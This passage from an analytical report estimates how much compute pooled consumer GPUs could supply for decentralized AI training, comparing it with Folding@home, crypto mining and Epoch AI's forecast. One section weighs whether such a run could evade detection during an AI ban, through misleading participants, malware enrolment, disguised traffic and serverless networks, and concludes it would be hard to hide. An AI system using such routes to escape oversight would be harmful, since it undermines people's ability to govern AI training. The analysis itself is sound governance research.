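The high case therefore needs several favourable inputs that tend not to occur together. If the errors in the four inputs were independent, the likely range would be roughly 6,000 to 150,000 GPUs. That calculation treats the ranges in the table as equally reliable, but the evidence is much better for availability than for recruitment.

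### Comparison with real pools

The best check is Folding@home's peak in 2020. Kryś and colleagues report that the project had 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million CPUs, and they calculate that the GPUs supplied about 94% of the computing power. (The CPU figure probably counts processor cores, because Gensyn puts the number of devices at 2 million and other reports put it at just over a million.)

| Pool | GPUs | Share of 200 million |
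|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B, gaming cards, late June 2026 | about 24 | 0.00001% |
| io.net, 2024, without fake GPUs | about 12,000 | 0.006% |
| Salad, active per day, November 2026 | about 16,000 | 0.008% |
| Pearl mining, May 2026 | 160,000 to 320,000 | 0.08% to 0.16% |
| Folding@home, 2020 peak | 280,000 | 0.14% |
| Ethereum mining, 2022 peak | 11 to 36 million | 6% to 18% |

Folding@home's total happens to equal the high case, but the project accepted a much wider range of graphics cards than a training run could. If owners of eligible cards joined a training run at the same rate, the organizer would have:

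200 million × 10% × 0.14% = 28,000 GPUs

This is close to the middle case, but reaching that rate took a pandemic and worldwide publicity, and the 280,000 GPUs may not all have been computing at once.

Salad and io.net, which needed customers as well as GPU owners, are nearer the bottom of the range. Ethereum is far above the range, partly because many miners bought cards to mine with. It is therefore better evidence of how much hardware people will buy for a steady income than of how many existing gaming PCs an organizer could recruit.

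### The middle case in H100s

A card with 12 or 16 GB is typically slower than an RTX 5090. If the average participating card has half the speed of an RTX 5090, it has about a tenth of the peak speed of an H100. With the 63% efficiency of Pluralis-8B, the middle case is equivalent to:

36,000 × 0.1 × 0.63 ≈ 2,300 H100s

This estimate may still be too high, because efficiency tends to fall as more copies of a model train side by side. If the organizer split a 72-billion-parameter model into 80 stages and put a copy of each stage on 450 cards, training would take about 3.3 times as much computation, according to Epoch AI's extrapolation from the DiLoCo experiments. That would leave the equivalent of 700 H100s. Averaging the copies more often than DiLoCo does might reduce that loss.

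*Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives a more favourable ratio. It estimates that data-centre GPUs were about three times as fast as consumer GPUs at training large models in 2025, which would make 36,000 consumer cards equivalent to about 12,000 data-centre GPUs. But that estimate is for high-end cards that one owner has bought and installed together. Mixed cards in private homes are worth about a fifth of that in the calculation above.

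The equivalent of 2,300 H100s would do about 8 × 10^24 operations in 100 days, some 16 times what the Covenant-72B run needed. This assumes the chips run at 40% of their peak speed. Meta reached 38% to 43% when it trained Llama 3.1, according to Gensyn.

The middle case is tiny, however, compared with the world's data centres, at about 0.015% of total AI computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts that total at more than 15 million H100 equivalents, based on each chip's peak speed for 8-bit calculations.

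The pool would also save little money if the organizer had to pay the cards' owners. At 12 cents an hour, half of what an RTX 5090 owner could earn elsewhere, 36,000 cards would cost about $10 million for 100 days. Renting 2,300 H100s for the same period would cost between $8 million and $17 million at the 2026 prices of $1.47 to $2.99 an hour.

### How the organizer changes the estimate

A volunteer project depends almost entirely on the appeal of its cause. Its members leave their computers on for much of the day, so availability is already good, and a popular cause can raise recruitment quickly. Folding@home had a large surge of volunteers this way, but it was short-lived. A project that matched Folding@home's peak participation rate among eligible owners would start with about 28,000 cards and have fewer than half of them after two months, unless it kept recruiting.

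Payment more clearly affects how long machines stay than how many join. When Salad paid extra for long runs, its home computers averaged about 92 hours between interruptions. A marketplace with enough money could probably recruit more owners than it does today, but none has tested this with hundreds of thousands of gaming PCs.

A token network pays contributors in its own cryptocurrency. According to Gensyn, early members get especially large rewards, which can taper off once the network is big enough. Paying in tokens can raise the recruited fraction, as it did for Pearl within months, and can enlarge the installed base by persuading people to buy hardware. Gensyn also warns that rewards can attract more supply than anyone needs. The promise of tokens attracted huge numbers of fake GPUs to io.net.

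Tokens can attract datacenter hardware as well as gaming PCs. *ImportAI 449* (Clark, 2026) describes the Covenant-72B network as about 20 participants with eight B200s each. A B200 is a little more than twice as fast as an H100, so those 160 chips had the peak speed of about 360 H100s. To get the same useful work from home computers, an organizer would need several thousand cards online, and more if the model's copies learned less efficiently. A network that rewards useful training will tend to favour people who own or rent servers.

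A company whose software is already on most gaming PCs could skip much of the recruitment problem. Nvidia is the obvious example, since it had 90% of desktop card shipments in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Desktop graphics card shipments hit four-year high of 12.5 million*. Suppose such a company invites 90% of eligible owners to take part and 5% agree, the low end of the joining rate that Anderson reported for people who learn about volunteer computing. If these owners don't change their habits, the company would have:

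20 million × 90% × 5% × 35% = 315,000 GPUs

This is probably close to the maximum for a pool that asks its members' permission, because many people who accept a pop-up invitation soon lose interest. Sony had the same advantage with the PlayStation 3, yet at most about 2% of the people who tried Folding@home on it were active at once. Turning the feature on by default would enrol more people, but owners would notice the noise and the electricity bill, and the company would risk damage to its reputation and probably lawsuits.

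A state could order owners to take part. There seems to be no precedent for this on home computers, so any compliance rate is a guess. If China has a quarter of the world's cards, 10% of those are eligible, half of the eligible cards' owners comply and their machines are free 60% of the time, the state would have 1.5 million GPUs. The government would also need to enforce the order in millions of homes.

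Buying cards would be much easier. IAPS estimates that a well-funded Chinese effort could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of consumer GPUs over ten years, or about a third as many if the United States improved its export controls and their enforcement. Chinese workshops reportedly already fit consumer cards with more memory for AI work. High-end consumer cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre GPUs and offer three to six times as much theoretical performance per dollar.

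These cards would sit in the state's own buildings, so they could run nearly all the time on fast local links. They would provide little evidence about pooling home computers, because the state would have bought the cards instead of recruiting their owners. The stockpile may also not be China's best option, since IAPS expects it to provide at most about a fifth of the computing power of the AI chips China makes itself.

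### Why a large pool would be hard to hide

In the middle case, 60,000 hosts are enrolled at any time. If they stay for an average of 91 days, the organizer needs about 66,000 more to replace those that leave during a 100-day run. The run would involve about 126,000 computers, or about 79,000 people at 1.6 computers per person.

If each of them independently had a one in 10,000 chance of telling the authorities, the organizer should expect about eight reports, and the chance of no report would be less than one in 2,000.

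*Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, a paper from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, makes a similar argument about secret training during an international ban. Its scenario involves tens of thousands of nodes that technicians have to visit, and a treaty that protects and rewards whistleblowers. Technicians would not need to visit home computers, but each computer would have an owner whom the organizer can't vet.

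The organizer could lie about the purpose. People might believe they were running a benchmark or a science project, and most would have no reason to report it. But an investigator could install any software that is open to the public, then watch what it does and which machines it contacts. Payments to tens of thousands of people would also leave records. Malware could enrol computers without permission, but it would have to move gigabytes of data and run a graphics card at full load for days without the owner noticing.

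Smaller groups have a better chance of staying hidden. Kryś and colleagues note that low-communication methods could disguise the traffic patterns of a training run. That would help an organizer with a few secret data centres far more than one who has to advertise for members.

A public run could still be hard to stop. Kryś and colleagues describe networks with no central server, in which the remaining machines reorganise themselves when some disappear. A government might know about such a run from the first day but have nobody it could order to shut it down. Present systems don't fully work this way, and Pluralis-8B relied on machines that Pluralis controlled.

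### The optimists' argument

Alexander Long, the founder of Pluralis, accepts that volunteers alone won't provide enough computing power. His *Decentralized Training Looms* (2024) compares Folding@home, the largest volunteer network in history, with the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to have by the end of 2024. Folding@home's peak, which he puts at 1.2 exaFLOPS, was less than a hundredth of the about 350 exaFLOPS those chips could do.

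Long hopes that rewards can attract hardware that goodwill can't. Bitcoin mining used about 150 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2022, or 17 gigawatts on average, while the H100s Meta planned to own would draw about 240 megawatts. Long compares electricity use because FLOPS don't measure the kind of calculation used in Bitcoin mining. By that comparison, a single protocol had already attracted about 70 times as much hardware as one of the largest AI companies planned to own.

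Long also answers the objection that nobody will join a network until it has produced something valuable. He says a small network can begin with narrow products, such as image generators or models that copy a particular voice, and attract more members as it moves on to larger ones. He thinks cost matters less than the quality of the final model, because the best model attracts many users, which spreads its training cost over more use. If a decentralized network can gather far more computing power than a company, he argues, it may train the best models even if it is less efficient.

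Gensyn similarly argues that volunteering limits a project's size because the volunteers bear the costs, and it cites Bitcoin and Ethereum to show how large paid networks can grow. It says Ethereum used about 70 terawatt-hours a year at its peak, across several million GPUs.

The two Ethereum figures don't fit together well. Seventy terawatt-hours a year is an average of 8 gigawatts, or 1,600 watts per card for five million cards. The network's hash rate implies 18 million cards, but even then each would draw more than 440 watts, about twice as much as a mid-range card. The electricity estimate is probably too high, though Ethereum was undoubtedly a very large pool of GPUs.

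In *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race*, Brukhman (2026) describes decentralized networks as a third competitor that is catching up faster than either the United States or China. He argues that decentralized training could also solve an economic problem facing China's open models, which he says about 80% of US AI startups build on. Brukhman has a financial interest in this view, since he hosts a podcast for the investment firm CoinFund, whose portfolio includes Pluralis (Mined with CoinFund, *The Most Nonconsensus Approach to Training Models*).

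### How many owners the argument needs

The largest AI data centres had about 300,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If each card equals 0.063 H100s, as in the middle case, matching one of these data centres would take almost 4.8 million cards working at once. With 60% availability, the organizer would have to recruit about 7.9 million hosts, or 40% of all eligible owners, compared with the 0.3% assumed in the middle case.

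Some arguments assume participation on that scale, including one from June 2026 that starts from 25% of US home PCs. In 2006, about a million computers worldwide took part in volunteer projects. Judging by its share of SETI@home hosts, the United States probably supplied about 400,000 of them. That is 25% of 1.6 million PCs, but the country had dozens of times that many.

A count of all home PCs also includes many that would be of little use for training. Peddie (2026), in *Q1’26 PC GPU shipments decreased by -7.5% from last quarter*, forecasts that only 12% of PCs will have a separate graphics chip. If owners of every kind of PC joined at the same rate, an organizer who recruited 25% of all PCs would get separate graphics chips in only 3% of all PCs, and some of those might have too little memory or too slow a connection.

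Even full participation would fall short of Long's hope for a network several orders of magnitude larger than any company's. The average card in use is probably between a fortieth and a twentieth as fast as an H100. All 200 million cards together would then equal 5 to 10 million H100s at peak speed, while Epoch AI counts AI chips equivalent to more than 15 million H100s. The optimists' case therefore depends on people buying new hardware for the network, as Bitcoin and Ethereum miners did, rather than on idle gaming PCs. That could happen if the rewards were large and lasted for years.

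### Epoch AI's forecast

Epoch AI reached a more cautious conclusion in December 2025, although it was impressed by recent growth. It reported that the computation used in decentralized training projects had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier training was growing about fivefold a year.

The largest decentralized runs used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 operations, about a thousandth of what the largest frontier models used. If compute for both kept growing at the same rates, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and close in about five and a half years, in mid-2031.

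Whether the faster trend can continue depends on how much hardware the networks can attract. Epoch AI looked at three comparable cases that might suggest a limit.

| Reference class | Size | What it could mean for training |
|---|---|---|
| Existing AI chips, some of them idle | 15.7 million H100 equivalents | A theoretical supply far larger than any single data centre |
| Folding@home at its peak | 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second | 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, similar to GPT-4 or Llama 3 |
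| Bitcoin mining | About $30 billion of equipment and buildings | A gigawatt data centre and a run of 3 × 10^27 operations |

Epoch AI thinks a project could reach only a small part of the idle AI chips, so it bases its range on the other two. From these, it estimates that networks such as Prime Intellect's, which trained INTELLECT-1, could grow 30- to 3,000-fold. If training runs also lasted longer, these networks could train models with 50 to 5,000 times as much computation as the decentralized runs of 2025.

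That is a lot of room, but Epoch AI still thinks these networks are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of computing power this decade. Frontier companies can afford more efficient data centres, so they have little reason to join. Even a network that matched them in raw computation would get less from it, because the methods that reduce communication also slow learning somewhat. Epoch AI expects decentralized models to remain important, though, partly because better algorithms and hardware should keep them from falling too far behind.

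The numbers support Epoch AI's conclusion more strongly than it suggests. Growing 20-fold a year, the networks would reach the 5,000-fold maximum in under three years, well before the two trends meet. Epoch AI says the current growth rate could last three to six years, but even three years would require an 8,000-fold increase.

The largest network also has less room to grow. Epoch AI puts Templar, the network behind Covenant-72B, at 9 × 10^17 useful operations per second. Folding@home's peak was less than three times that. A 100-day run on the scale of the Bitcoin comparison would need about 400 times Templar's speed.

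The 2026 runs do not show the trend continuing. Twenty-fold growth from the top of Epoch AI's range would mean a run of about 10^25 operations by the end of the year. Covenant-72B used about 5 × 10^23, and Pluralis-8B about 3 × 10^22. Larger runs may be under way, and two runs are too few to establish a new trend.

### Are the comparisons fair to consumer GPUs?

Of the three reference classes, only Folding@home consists mainly of ordinary people's hardware. Kryś and colleagues warn that its speed doesn't translate directly into training speed, because protein simulation is a different kind of work.

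Some of the differences favour training. Folding@home's GPUs averaged about 8 trillion operations per second, while a card half as fast as an RTX 5090 does about 100 trillion of the lower-precision operations used in training. The same number of newer cards would therefore have about 12 times the peak speed. But if only a tenth of the cards were eligible, this gain would almost disappear:

28,000 cards × 100 trillion = 2.8 × 10^18 operations per second

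This is very close to the 2.43 × 10^18 that Epoch AI used, but it is a peak speed. A data centre achieves about 40% of its peak, and a home network with 63% of that efficiency would achieve about 25% of its peak. Over 100 days, the 28,000 cards would do about 6 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of Epoch AI's 2 × 10^25. Epoch AI's estimate also assumes Folding@home could have stayed at its peak for 100 days. If volunteers left at the usual rate and nobody replaced them, the total would fall by roughly another half.

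Bitcoin is a poor guide to consumer GPUs. Epoch AI estimated from one mining company's expenses that the network's equipment and buildings would cost $30 billion. Most of that money pays for specialised machines that can't train a model, and for sites with cheap electricity. If investors spent the same amount on AI training, they would probably buy data-centre chips. The comparison with Bitcoin is reasonable for decentralized networks in general, which can include many small data centres, but it doesn't show how many gamers would lend their PCs.

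Ethereum is a fairer comparison because its miners used graphics cards. If it had about 18 million cards and a tenth of them met the requirements of a training run, those 1.8 million would equal about 113,000 H100s at the middle case's efficiency, more than a third of one of the largest data centres of 2025. If training paid as well as mining did, more people would buy suitable cards, and the pool could be several times larger. But miners received roughly $20 million a day even near the end of Ethereum mining. Paying that much for 100 days would take about $2 billion, which could instead rent almost 280,000 H100s for the whole period at $2.99 an hour, if that many were available.
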